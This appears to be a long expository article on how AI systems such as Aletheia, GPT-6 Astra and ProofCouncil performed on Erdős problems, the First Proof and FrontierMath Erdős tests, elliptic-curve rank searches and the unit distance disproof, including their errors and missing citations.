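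| Stage | Number | Share of previous stage | Share of all 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems tried | 700 | | 100% |
| Passed Aletheia's verifier | 212 | 30% | 30% |
| Clearly right or wrong | 200 | 94% | 29% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 31.5% | 9% |
| Correct for the intended question | 13 | 21% | 1.9% |
| Apparently new | 4 | 31% | 0.6% |

Jiang and colleagues caution against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs. The 13 include solutions that Aletheia found in the literature, and nobody had independently established that all 700 problems were open. The four new solutions amount to 0.6% of the problems, and even that figure counts two that settled only one part of a problem with several parts. But the team graded only the responses that the verifier passed, so the 488 it rejected may include correct proofs.

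The verifier accepted at least 22% of the wrong responses. That figure, 137 of 625, assumes that all 488 rejected responses were wrong, and the rate would be higher if some of them were correct. The unreliable checker in the earlier invented example did about as badly, accepting 20% of wrong proofs. The verifier was still useful because it spared the mathematicians more than two thirds of the reading, but a response it accepted was more than twice as likely to be wrong as right.

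### Correct answers to the wrong question

Most of the technically correct solutions were worthless because they answered a different question. Usually, Aletheia had misread a term with several accepted meanings. Bloom's site states which definitions it uses, but the team had not given them to Aletheia. One term it misread was "convolution", a way to combine two sequences into a third. The sixth term of an additive convolution comes from multiplying terms whose positions add up to 6, such as the second and fourth, while a Dirichlet convolution uses terms whose positions multiply to 6, such as the second and third. A theorem about one kind need not hold for the other. Including the site's definitions in the prompt might have prevented many of these 50 failures.

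A missing condition can also make a hard problem easy, as in Problem 654, one of the four counted as new. The question is whether, given $n$ points in the plane with no four on a circle, some point must have nearly $n$ different distances to the others. Aletheia found a simple counterexample with half the points on the vertical axis at heights $3^k$ and $-3^k$, and half on the horizontal axis at $2^k$ and $-2^k$, for a range of values of $k$. From any point on the vertical axis, the points at $2^k$ and $-2^k$ are equally far away, so the $n/2$ points on the horizontal axis account for only $n/4$ distances. The other points on the vertical axis add fewer than $n/2$, for a total below $3n/4$. The same bound holds for points on the horizontal axis, and the choice of powers of 2 and 3 ensures that no circle passes through four of the points.

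Erdős had also asked the question elsewhere with the extra condition that no three points lie on a line, which rules out this arrangement. Aletheia noticed that version but answered it incorrectly. The team therefore counted the counterexample as a partial solution, though it fully answered the question as the site then stated it.

Problem 75, discussed in an appendix by Feng and colleagues, went wrong even though the site had copied it accurately. It concerns infinite graphs that need $\aleph_1$ colors, the smallest uncountable number, to give neighboring vertices different colors. The question is whether such a graph can be sparse in all its finite parts, so that any large set of $n$ vertices includes almost $n$ (more than $n^{1-\epsilon}$, for any fixed $\epsilon>0$) with no edges between them. Aletheia correctly showed that it can, using a theorem Chris Lambie-Hanson published in 2020.

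Outside experts then told the team that Erdős had intended a different question, which he had himself misstated in a 1995 paper. Aletheia also answered a stronger version, in which the set without edges must contain a fixed fraction of the $n$ vertices. The corrected form of that version requires the whole graph to have only $\aleph_1$ vertices. Aletheia's graph has more, so its proof works only without that condition.

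Aletheia wrote these proofs in ordinary language. Writing them in Lean would not have helped, because Lean's kernel cannot check whether a problem is the one Erdős intended.

### Solutions that already existed

The team spent longer checking whether solutions were already known, and whether they answered the intended question, than checking the proofs. At one point it had nine apparently new solutions. That number fell to four as the team searched the literature, showed the proofs to outside experts and published them, but no solution was dropped because of a mathematical error.

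Aletheia found an explicit solution in the existing literature for five of the 13 problems. For four more, it produced its own proof, but people later found that the problem had already been solved. One of these four was Problem 397, which turned out to match a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test. Aletheia had found the same counterexample before GPT-5.2 Pro did.

Problem 1089, a more troubling case, asks how many points in $d$-dimensional space are enough to guarantee $n$ different distances between them, and how this number grows with $d$. Eiichi and Etsuko Bannai had answered it in a passing remark in 1981, apparently unaware that Erdős had asked it. According to its reasoning log, Aletheia never opened their paper but mentioned the sequel many times. Feng and colleagues consider this a very likely case of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something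 from its training data without crediting it.

The team could sometimes rule out copying. After it published its results, Wouter van Doorn, a regular on Bloom's site, pointed out that Aletheia's solution to part of Problem 935 used the same construction that he had posted under another problem on November 20, 2025. The team checked the log and found that Aletheia had not opened that page, and the comment was too recent to be in the model's training data. If the comment had been older, the log would not have shown whether the model had learned the construction in training.

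Feng and colleagues suspect that people found the remaining solutions years ago too, but never published them because they seemed unimportant. They argue that this also explains why AI results on Erdős problems so often turn out to be already known, which rarely happens with human research.

### The four new results

The team's experts judged that none of the four amounts to a research paper and that some are at the level of student exercises. Problem 652 follows immediately from a known theorem, which Aletheia cited with the wrong exponents and a theorem number that the team could not find in the source it named. On Problem 1040, Aletheia answered one question correctly but got the other wrong because it relied on a result that holds only under extra assumptions.

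Problem 1051 is the most substantial. It concerns increasing sequences of whole numbers that grow at least as fast as $c^{2^n}$ for some $c>1$, such as 4, 16, 256, 65,536, where each term is the square of the one before. The question is whether the sum

$$\frac{1}{a_1a_2}+\frac{1}{a_2a_3}+\frac{1}{a_3a_4}+\cdots$$

must be irrational, meaning that it cannot equal a fraction of two whole numbers. Aletheia proved that it must.

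Suppose the sum were a fraction with denominator $q$. Let $P_n$ be the product of the first $n$ terms of the sequence, and let $R_n$ be the part of the sum from $1/(a_na_{n+1})$ onward. Then $qP_nR_n$ is a positive whole number, so it is at least 1, and

$$R_n \ge \frac{1}{qP_n}.$$

Aletheia showed that under this assumption the sequence must grow very regularly, with $a_n^{1/2^n}$ approaching a limit $L>1$ and $P_n^{1/2^n}$ approaching $L^2$. But terms that grow this fast make $R_n$ shrink roughly like $L^{-3\cdot 2^n}$. The inequality then forces the limit of $P_n^{1/2^n}$ to be at least $L^3$, so $L^2\ge L^3$, which is impossible when $L>1$.

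The argument uses classical ideas, but the team found no earlier proof that it seemed to copy. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate and one of the paper's authors, later formalized the argument in Lean. Barreto and other mathematicians worked with Aletheia and Deep Think to extend the result in a separate paper.

### What the grading took

Grading took a large effort, though Feng and colleagues do not report the hours or money they spent on it. They credit 18 of the paper's 24 authors with mathematical contributions. After the verifier filtered the responses, the mathematicians had about 16 to grade for each one that correctly answered the intended question, and 53 for each new result. Feng and colleagues write that evaluating the responses to all 700 problems would have been infeasible.

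Even careful graders sometimes disagreed. Five mathematicians examined Aletheia's original solution to Problem 1051. Four accepted it, but the fifth marked it wrong because an important step relied on unspecified "standard comparison theorems". They debated the step and still disagreed, so the paper uses a solution from another run.

Claims that AI speeds up mathematics usually compare the time taken by one successful run with the time a person would have needed. Feng and colleagues point out that this comparison leaves out the hours people spend reading wrong proofs, fixing subtle errors and searching for earlier solutions.

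### Attempts by outsiders and Tao's wiki

Hobbyists and students were using public models to work on the same list. Barreto and Liam Price, who had studied some mathematics in college before dropping out, began giving batches of problems to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Quanta Magazine reports that the model made little progress when they told it that a problem was open, so they wrote prompts that made the problem seem easier. Price ran a manual version of Aletheia's loop, pasting each solution into a new conversation and asking the model to check it, until a solution passed.

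On Christmas morning they announced that they believed Problem 333 was the first Erdős problem a language model had solved by itself. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. Aletheia had already found that solution, and Feng and colleagues say their team posted the correction.

By January 4, 2026, Barreto and Price had a solution to Problem 728, which GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle solved together and Nat Sothanaphan then wrote up for human readers. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how the site's users decided how to classify the solution. The problem was vaguely worded, so they first had to work out what Erdős had meant. Some also believed that the solution drew on a human's mathematical observation, which would have disqualified it as autonomous. Barreto explained that nobody had given the model such a hint, and Tao vouched for the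 result. The users then accepted it as the first Erdős problem that AI had solved autonomously with no earlier solution known. Barreto has since stressed that the proof closely follows earlier human arguments.

Tao had set up a public wiki to record contributions like these. It lists autonomous work separately from collaboration between people and AI, and records whether anyone has found an earlier solution. Bloom wrote in the Zulip Chat Archive in February 2026 that the site now took each problem's status from the wiki, though he still set by hand the color that marks a problem as open or solved. Jiang and colleagues counted well over a hundred entries for human–AI collaboration in the wiki's latest data, which run to June 30, 2026.

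The wiki shows the kinds of results people have obtained, but readers can't calculate a success rate from it because few people report their failures. Tao praised Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven for publishing their failures as well as their successes with language models on open problems. Aletheia's run is valuable because its failures were reported too.

Its success rate, however, comes from a late-2025 system working on one list of problems, and even then it was not the limit of what Aletheia could do. Liu records that by February 2026 the agent had produced a research paper in arithmetic geometry without human intervention. In May an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a far more important problem than any Aletheia solved in its December run.

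## Two tests with fixed problems: First Proof and FrontierMath Erdős

The 700 Erdős problems that Aletheia tried were an awkward test because some already had solutions, others were ambiguous, and nobody knew beforehand how hard each one was. In 2026 two groups set up more controlled tests, each with a fixed list of problems and a full report of the failures. First Proof uses questions that mathematicians have answered in their own research but not yet published, so no model should have seen the answers. FrontierMath Erdős uses unanswered questions and accepts only proofs in Lean.

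### First Proof's trial run in February

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and nine colleagues (2026) posed ten questions from their own research. Most were lemmas from larger papers, and each had a proof of roughly five pages or less. The mathematicians posted encrypted answers in early February 2026, invited anyone to try the questions, and released the answers on February 13.

On February 4 and 5 they gave the questions to two leading public models, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, without steering them. Each author then commented on the best answer to their own question. Only the answers to Questions 9 and 10 were essentially correct. Tamara Kolda, who had set Question 10, judged the model's method to be faster than her own and planned to borrow from it. She also searched the literature and found the main idea in an earlier paper that the model had not cited.

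Several failures resembled Aletheia's correct answers to the wrong question. Lauren Williams, of Harvard, had asked for a random process that settles into a particular distribution, and had ruled out processes whose rules use the formula for that distribution. The models proposed the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method that uses that formula and works for any distribution. Martin Hairer's question had a different weakness, in that a very short sketch of the proof was already on his homepage. GPT-5.2 Pro cited the sketch as if it were a detailed proof.

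Many other groups tried the questions with their own systems. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, notes that the First Proof team did not officially verify these groups' results and that nobody could independently check whether people had helped, so it is hard to say how much the public added to the two answers.

Google and OpenAI did better than the public models. Liu records that a majority of assessors accepted six of the solutions from Google's Aletheia. OpenAI used an internal model that was still in training. Its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that at least five of the model's ten attempts (Questions 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) have a high chance of being correct. OpenAI initially believed the answer to Question 2 as well, but changed its mind after reading First Proof's commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

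OpenAI's five proofs involved human help after the initial prompt. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful earlier, asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs after experts had commented, and passed material between it and ChatGPT for checking, formatting and style. For some questions, a person picked the best of several attempts. The model was also still being trained during the test. According to James Lee, an OpenAI researcher, it could answer Questions 9 and 10 at the start, then solved Question 6 and, two days later, Question 4. OpenAI conceded that the process was "not as clean as we would like".

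### A refereed test in June

For the June round, First Proof ran every system itself. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes four systems. All had to be built on models the public could use, which excluded Aletheia and the unreleased full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. One system was GPT-5.5 Pro, which received a single prompt for each problem. The other three were harnesses, programs that call a model many times and have it check and revise its work. All three came from academic teams: ProofCouncil from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, Momus from Princeton, and a harness from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Each system had 24 hours for all ten problems, and no human could intervene.

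Mathematicians contributed problems with proofs of at most eight pages and recorded in advance how hard they thought each one was. They also tried candidate problems on several public models, with a limit of 30 minutes. None of those models solved any of the ten problems in First Proof's final set. The organizers dropped two other candidates because a model had found literature that made them easy to answer. The screening probably made the final ten somewhat harder for AI than an ordinary sample of short research problems.

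ProofCouncil produced nothing for Problem 6 because its connection to OpenAI's models kept timing out, so there were 39 submissions to grade. First Proof replaced the systems' names with animal names and gave each submission to two or three of its 30 expert referees. They could call a proof essentially flawless, ask for minor revisions, ask for major revisions, or reject it, and the first two grades were passes. An error counted as minor if the referee was confident that a mathematician in the field could fix it without anyone reviewing the repair.

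Between them, the systems passed seven of the ten problems. Jiang and colleagues warn against reading this as a 70% score for any one system, since different systems passed different problems. ProofCouncil did best, followed by the UCLA harness, GPT-5.5 Pro and Momus. Momus's developers reported that technical faults had corrupted its runs.

Published accounts differ slightly on the best score. *ProofCouncil* (2026), by the harness's developers, reports six passes for the harness and four for GPT-5.5 Pro, excluding Problem 10. First Proof's later comparisons imply seven and five, which would match if both systems passed Problem 10. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* put the best model at "six or seven".

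Either way, the harness added about two passes with much the same model. For all ten problems, ProofCouncil used about $3,190 in model calls, while GPT-5.5 Pro used $117, or about $12 per problem. The UCLA harness cost about $4,800, so spending more did not guarantee a better result.

The time people had needed to solve a problem did not reliably predict whether the systems could solve it. Problem 5, on the long-run behavior of a randomly driven equation, had taken its three contributors four to five weeks and a combination of different specialties. One system solved it with a new approach that impressed the referees. Larry Guth had spent about a third of his working time for roughly two weeks on his Problem 4, about maps between four-dimensional boxes, and no system made substantial progress on it. Williams told Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems were not necessarily harder, but tended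 to be further from anything in the existing literature.

A pass did not always mean a complete solution. In Problem 3, some weights add up to 1, and each is switched on independently with probability $p$. The question is for which $p$ the switched-on weights have at least a probability $p$ of totaling $p$ or more. With three equal weights and $p=0.4$, at least two must be on, and the chance of that is

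$$3(0.4)^2(0.6)+(0.4)^3=0.352,$$

which is too low. The mathematicians who set the problem had proved that the inequality holds when $p$ is at most $10^{-46}$, and thought it might hold up to 1/3. ProofCouncil showed that it fails everywhere between 1/3 and 1 except at 1/2. It proved the inequality for 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and for a family of fractions, 2/6, 2/7, 2/8 and so on, that appeared to be new. It missed the link to a well-known conjecture on which the human proof depends. All three referees still passed it, which seems fair for a question nobody has fully answered. The UCLA harness attempted more and failed, because its proof relied on a false lemma.

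### Missing citations

The referees' most serious complaint was about credit. Problem 2 came from Richard Schwartz of Brown University, who had recently settled an almost 50-year-old conjecture by proving how short a strip of paper can be and still form a Möbius band, a loop with a half twist. For First Proof he changed the kind of map involved so that a system could not just quote the theorem, and wrote beforehand that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that did not resemble his own.

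Three systems solved the problem, all by adapting Schwartz's proof. ProofCouncil followed his paper line by line in places, down to the labels on the diagrams, but never cited it. The UCLA harness cited two older papers on the subject but not his. One referee, evidently Schwartz, wrote of the omission that "it is pretty shocking that mine is not". Abouzaid and colleagues say a journal would probably have immediately rejected a human submission for this. All three proofs passed because the rules did not let referees rate a correct and comprehensible proof below "minor revisions" for poor citations or writing.

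Faulty citations were common, and Problem 2 was an extreme case. Referees flagged missing or incorrect references in six of ProofCouncil's nine submissions and at least eight of GPT-5.5 Pro's ten, although the harnesses had tried to check citations. They also complained that the proofs often explained routine steps in great detail but passed over the hardest ones, sometimes citing "standard arguments". This makes a wrong proof slow to reject, because a referee has to read a lot of correct mathematics before reaching the gap.

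The expert referees often disagreed. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes an attempt to turn their reports into a test for automatic proof checkers. The test excluded one system whose proofs were full of errors, then kept only the 16 of about 30 proofs on which the referees agreed. Some of the disagreements may have been between neighboring grades, and First Proof's editors combined the reports into one verdict for each proof, but a score of six or seven should still be treated as approximate.

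### Higher scores in October

By October the best systems had improved. First Proof (2026) reported that ProofCouncil, now built mainly on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved nine of ten new problems, and that GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven. Each problem was solved by at least one of the five systems tested. The contributors' proofs could be up to 12 pages long this time, and the referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately.

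The organizers also introduced negative scores for wrong answers, so a system could score higher by leaving a problem blank than by answering it incorrectly. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), Siege, a harness from Anthropic, left some problems blank. The penalty makes the test more like real use, where somebody has to read every wrong proof a system submits.

One entrant, Humanize, used Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Its submissions cost about $2,000 in total, and all of them contained major errors. Reviewers thought it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of the previous December. Mathematicians who could not pay for closed models, or did not want to depend on them, were therefore far behind.

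GPT-6 Astra alone cost $36 for all ten problems. ProofCouncil cost $1,888, or about $930 more for each of its two extra solutions. Citations had improved but remained weak, with referees finding them adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. Jiang and colleagues caution against pooling the June and October results, because both the problems and the scoring had changed. For the same reason, the rise from June to October is only a rough measure of progress, although the price fell sharply.

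### FrontierMath Erdős

First Proof tests whether a system can solve problems within an expert's reach, while FrontierMath Erdős requires results beyond what any expert has achieved. Bloom had criticized the use of his whole website as a benchmark because its problems are uneven. For this test, he went through 652 open problems and picked those that looked hardest and most interesting. Solving any of them had to merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human did it.

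Bloom chose 68 conjectures from 65 problems. The selection reflects his taste, and seven of the problems are about sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different. Fifty of the Lean statements came from the Formal Conjectures library. A model translated the other 18 into Lean, and Bloom checked that each translation matched the original problem.

The model under test works as an agent that can run code and consult a stored collection of 476,000 mathematics papers, but has no internet access. It gets one attempt at each conjecture and must prove or disprove it within 72 hours and a $300 budget. A proof or disproof is accepted only if it passes Comparator's check.

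Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models in this way. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 resolved none. At Astra's success rate, a solution costs about $10,000 on average, which Adamczewski and Bloom think may be modest for an important open problem.

One of the two solutions settled Problem 74. A graph is bipartite if its vertices can be colored with two colors so that neighbors always differ. The problem concerns nearly bipartite graphs, where every subgraph with $n$ vertices can be made bipartite by deleting at most $f(n)$ edges, and $f(n)$ grows without limit but very slowly. Erdős, András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi suspected that such a graph could need infinitely many colors, however slowly $f$ grew. GPT-6 Astra proved that three colors are always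 enough if $f$ grows slowly enough.

Its proof removes edges in stages to break the graph's odd cycles (loops with an odd number of edges), starting with the short ones. Without odd cycles, two colors are enough. The proof then restores the edges stage by stage, using the third color in controlled places to repair any clashes. The other solution, to Problem 126, considers the sums of pairs from any set of $n$ positive whole numbers. It shows that the minimum number of different prime factors these sums have between them grows faster than $\log n$.

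A third success, a disproof of Problem 1, did not count toward the score. OpenAI had not yet published GPT-6 Astra's prices, so the software calculated its costs at an older model's rates and let it spend almost twice the intended budget. Adamczewski and Bloom excluded the disproof, which had cost $405, when they corrected the costs.

Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and he called it "perhaps my first serious problem". The problem is to find how small the largest of $n$ positive whole numbers can be if every subset has a different sum. Powers of two work, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, but 3, 5, 6 and 7 also work and have a smaller maximum. Erdős conjectured that the maximum is always at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that for any $\epsilon>0$, there are sets of $n$ numbers, for arbitrarily large $n$, whose maximum is at most $\epsilon 2^n$.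 It built them from a sequence of matrices whose determinants shrink to zero. While trying to understand the argument, Bloom rewrote it in terms of lattices (regular grids of points in space), which he found more natural.

Adamczewski and Bloom then made more attempts with the same model, often with larger budgets, and resolved two further conjectures. Counting every attempt, the successes were:

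| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, 74 and 126, and the other models solved none. It solved both on every attempt, so its successes were not luck. Without those repeated runs, two successes against none would be weak evidence that it was better than the other models. From a first reading, the runs also appear to contain three different arguments for each problem.

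Of the 63 conjectures that remained, the team made two to five attempts at each of 56 and solved none. All the attempts together cost over $220,000 and raised the number solved from two to five. This model seems to have been unable to solve most of the list at these budgets, and a few more attempts would probably not have changed that.

### What a Lean-only test leaves out

A model can find a correct argument and still score nothing, because it has to write every step in Lean. This may be laborious, and the argument may rely on well-known theorems that nobody has yet added to Mathlib. A human author would just cite such a theorem, but the model would first have to prove it in Lean, which might use more of the $300 budget than the new argument itself. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore say that their scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability.

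Partial results also receive no credit. If a model showed that one of the conjectures implies a famous open problem such as the Collatz conjecture, mathematicians would often consider the matter settled, but the test would count it as a failure. A conjecture could also be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's axioms, in which case no model could get credit for it. It is unknown how much these limits lower the scores. To measure this, experts would have to read the failed attempts and look for good arguments, and the test uses Lean to avoid that work.

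The benefit of Lean is clearest when a system tries too many problems for anyone to referee. Google DeepMind's proving agent, AlphaProof Nexus, resolved nine of 353 Erdős statements and 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences. The proofs needed no referees, but experts still had to judge how many problems they resolved in full. When Adamczewski and Bloom reexamined the nine Erdős results, they found only four clearly resolved problems. For example, the agent had settled two of the three parts of Problem 12 and only a variant of Problem 138, so both remain open.

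The library splits some problems into parts and includes easier and harder variants from the commentary, so the 353 is not a count of problems either. Adamczewski and Bloom are also wary of the sequence conjectures, which were machine-translated from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences and are of uncertain mathematical significance. The higher success rate on these conjectures, 9% against under 3% on the Erdős statements, may mainly reflect the choice of material.

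### The search for high-rank elliptic curves

Some problems ask for an example instead of a proof, such as the long-running search for unusual elliptic curves. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation of the form $y^2=x^3+ax+b$, with a restriction on $a$ and $b$. Number theorists look for its rational points, where both coordinates are fractions or whole numbers. For example, $(3,5)$ is a rational point on $y^2=x^3-2$, since $25=27-2$. The tangent there meets the curve again at $(1.29,\,0.383)$, which is also rational, and repeating such steps produces infinitely many more. A curve's rank is the number of independent starting points needed to reach all its other rational points, with at most finitely many exceptions, and this curve has rank 1.

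Most elliptic curves have rank 0 or 1, and nobody knows whether the rank can be arbitrarily high. The record stood at 28 for 18 years before it reached 29 in August 2024. In November 2026, Quanta Magazine published an update headlined "Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits". It noted that very similar-looking equations can describe curves with profoundly different properties. This may be partly why the search is hard for a machine, because adjusting the numbers in a promising equation does not reliably produce a better one.

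AI has nevertheless broken the record for elliptic curve rank. Bischoff reports in *Anthropic’s AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that Alpöge and the cryptographer Ava Howell used an internal version of Claude to find curves of rank at least 30 and at least 31 within a few days. They know the field well but gave the model a fairly simple prompt. The Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard's *curve #302*, which Howell submitted on August 23, 2026, lists 31 independent points, so a computer can check that the rank is at least 31 regardless of how the points were found.

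AI's progress here may have been slow compared with its own results on theorems, but not compared with mathematicians' progress. Raising the highest known rank by two was quick by the field's standards. But neither a higher record nor a search that stops finding curves can settle whether ranks grow without limit.

### Why the scores do not compare

GPT-6 Astra passed seven of ten problems in First Proof's October round at under $4 each, and resolved two of 68 in FrontierMath Erdős with a budget of $300 each. The tests were only weeks apart. Differences between the problems probably explain most of the gap. Every First Proof question had a known proof of at most 12 pages, whereas specialists had failed for decades to resolve many of Bloom's conjectures, and some may have no short proof.

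The scores also differ because the tests have different standards for passing. First Proof accepts an argument in ordinary language with small, repairable errors and lets the author cite known theorems, whereas FrontierMath Erdős requires a complete formal proof. A model that has the right idea but makes one careless error could pass First Proof and fail FrontierMath Erdős.

Scores also depend on the budget, even within a single test. ProofCouncil scored nine out of ten in October using many calls to several models, while GPT-6 Astra scored seven using one query per problem. The 3% result on FrontierMath Erdős came from one attempt under a spending limit, and the same model reached 5 of 68, or 7%, when Adamczewski and Bloom kept trying.

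Ten is also a small number of problems. If they were a random sample of similar questions, seven passes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Bulk runs reduce this uncertainty, but their results are often checked less thoroughly. OpenAI tried roughly 4,000 problems for its October release, and about half of the resulting manuscripts were unverified when it published them, according to Liu.

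## The unit distance problem: found by a model, explained by mathematicians

On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946 about distances between points. The result came from a run with a single prompt and is unusually well documented. OpenAI published the prompt and the model's answer word for word, and nine outside mathematicians published their own version of the proof along with their opinions of it.

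The problem is to place $n$ points in the plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly distance 1 apart. In an example from Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, nine points make eight such pairs in a line and 12 in a three-by-three grid. Erdős did better by shrinking the grid so that points several steps apart are at distance 1. For instance, if neighboring points are $1/\sqrt5$ apart, a point is exactly distance 1 from the point one step across and two steps up. In *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates*, Emmerich (2026) counts 1,848 unit distances in a 23-by-23 grid with this spacing. With a spacing of 1, the same 529 points would have only 1,012.

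Erdős showed that the best such grids have about $n^{1+c/\log\log n}$ unit distances for some constant $c$. The exponent approaches 1 very slowly as $n$ grows. He conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, and later offered $500 for a proof or disproof. The best known upper bound, from 1984, is a constant times $n^{4/3}$.

### Why the new construction beats the grid

The grid's advantage fades because of how whole numbers split into sums of two squares. The number 5 is $1+4$, which gives eight moves of length $\sqrt5$, such as one across and two up. The number 65, or $5\times13$, is both $1+64$ and $16+49$, which gives 16 moves, and $5\times13\times17$ gives 32. Each extra prime that is one more than a multiple of 4 doubles the number of moves. But these primes keep getting larger, so each doubling requires a bigger increase in the size of the grid than the last.

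The model got more moves without larger primes by using algebraic number fields. These are number systems made by adding solutions of polynomial equations, such as $\sqrt5$ or $i=\sqrt{-1}$, to the ordinary fractions. Erdős's grid comes from the field made by adding only $i$. The point $(a,b)$ corresponds to the number $a+bi$, and primes of the right kind split into pairs of factors, such as $5=(2+i)(2-i)$ and $13=(3+2i)(3-2i)$. Multiplying one factor from each pair gives a move. For example, $(2+i)(3+2i)=4+7i$ and $(2+i)(3-2i)=8-i$ both have length $\sqrt{65}$.

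In a larger field, whose numbers need $2f$ coordinates, a single prime such as 101 can split into $f$ pairs, giving $2^f$ choices. The model kept the primes fixed and let $f$ grow.

The points then form a regular lattice in a space made of $f$ separate planes. Each choice of factors gives a shift that moves a lattice point by distance 1 in every plane. The construction takes a bounded piece of this lattice and projects it onto one of the planes. No two points land on the same spot, and any two points in the piece that differ by one of these shifts end up at distance 1.

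Suppose the piece contains $n\le A^f$ points, and each has on average at least $b^f$ others at distance 1, with $b>1$. Then the number of unit distances is at least

$$\tfrac12\,n\,b^f\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,n^{1+\delta},\qquad \delta=\frac{\log b}{\log A}.$$

With the invented values $A=100$ and $b=1.1$, $\delta$ would be about 0.02. $\delta$ stays the same as $n$ grows, whereas the grid's gain in the exponent shrinks to zero.

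Keeping $b$ above 1 is difficult because many choices of factors do not correspond to an actual number in the field, and more choices are lost in complicated fields. The model controlled these losses with a theorem that Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich published in 1964, which yields infinite towers of larger and larger fields that remain well behaved. The model started from $\ell$ simple fields. For each plane, the logarithm of the loss then grows roughly like $\ell\log\ell$, but the number of primes that split fully grows like $\ell^2$, so the gain exceeds the loss once $\ell$ is large.

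The model's answer gave no value for $\delta$. The outside mathematicians' simplified proof gives about $6\times10^{-38}$. With that value, the extra factor $n^\delta$ reaches 2 only when $n$ has around $5\times10^{36}$ digits. One of these mathematicians, Will Sawin of Princeton, soon sharpened every step and raised the exponent to 1.014 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (Sawin, 2026). Emmerich reached 1.0152 by searching for better parameters in Sawin's formula. By late May, the online table *Erdős unit distance exponent* listed claims up to 1.0358, several found with help from ChatGPT and all marked unverified. The upper bound is still 4/3, so the true exponent remains unknown.

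### From the prompt to the published proof

OpenAI (2026) reports that the company was testing a new general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems. An AI system wrote the prompt, which OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* reproduces. The prompt required a complete proof or disproof of Erdős's bound, not partial progress, and contained no hint about which answer was right or which methods to try.

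The model replied with about three dense pages containing the whole construction. People at OpenAI looked at the answer only after an automated grader had rated it very likely correct. Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked the proof. OpenAI then sent outside mathematicians a draft that had been rewritten with AI assistance.

They also saw an edited version of the model's reasoning. Arul Shankar, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, noted that most of it was a search for a counterexample, although nearly everyone believed the conjecture. The model went quickly through ideas from many areas, then worked methodically once it reached the right one.

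Daniel Litt, also at Toronto, knew the Golod–Shafarevich theory and soon became convinced that the proof was correct. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) describes how the group then simplified it. The model had used a large but fixed set of primes, and had to balance their number carefully against the losses. Sawin saw that one prime is enough if it is raised to a high power. Victor Wang suggested a simpler kind of tower. The resulting proof takes a few pages, and a graduate student with a course or two in algebraic number theory could follow it.

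The mathematicians also traced the ideas to earlier work. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar counting argument for a different purpose, and Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had built towers with even stronger properties. The model's answer named standard theorems but cited no papers. Melanie Matchett Wood, of Harvard, told Scientific American that a human who knew the earlier work and did not credit it would be guilty of "professional malpractice".

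Sawin explained why specialists had missed the construction. The natural way to generalize Erdős's grid is to choose one larger field and let the points spread out within it. Every choice of field gives Erdős's bound to leading order, so nothing suggests that a sequence of larger fields would help. Jacob Tsimerman had once tried to build a counterexample from fields of limited size. He had thought of letting their size grow, but considered it a frightening prospect that often does not work out.

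The experts who first vouched for the result had relied on reading it, and computer verification came later. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports a 14,831-line Lean version that assumes two published theorems about towers of fields instead of proving them.

### What Gowers and Litt made of it

As of the GPT-5 collection of November 2025, Timothy Gowers had not yet seen a model make a decisive contribution. But he wrote that he would have recommended this paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's most selective journals, "without any hesitation", and that no earlier AI proof had come close.

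Gowers at first misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be finished, and was relieved to learn it was a disproof. A proof would probably have needed a major new idea, but he could imagine a machine finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky.

To make this less of a gut feeling, Gowers proposed measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For the unit distance proof, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalize the grid, and to try ever larger fields while keeping the primes small. Gowers suspected Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of Erdős's related distinct distances problem would need many more. He admitted this was speculation, and he did not expect AI to stay limited to proofs with short hints.

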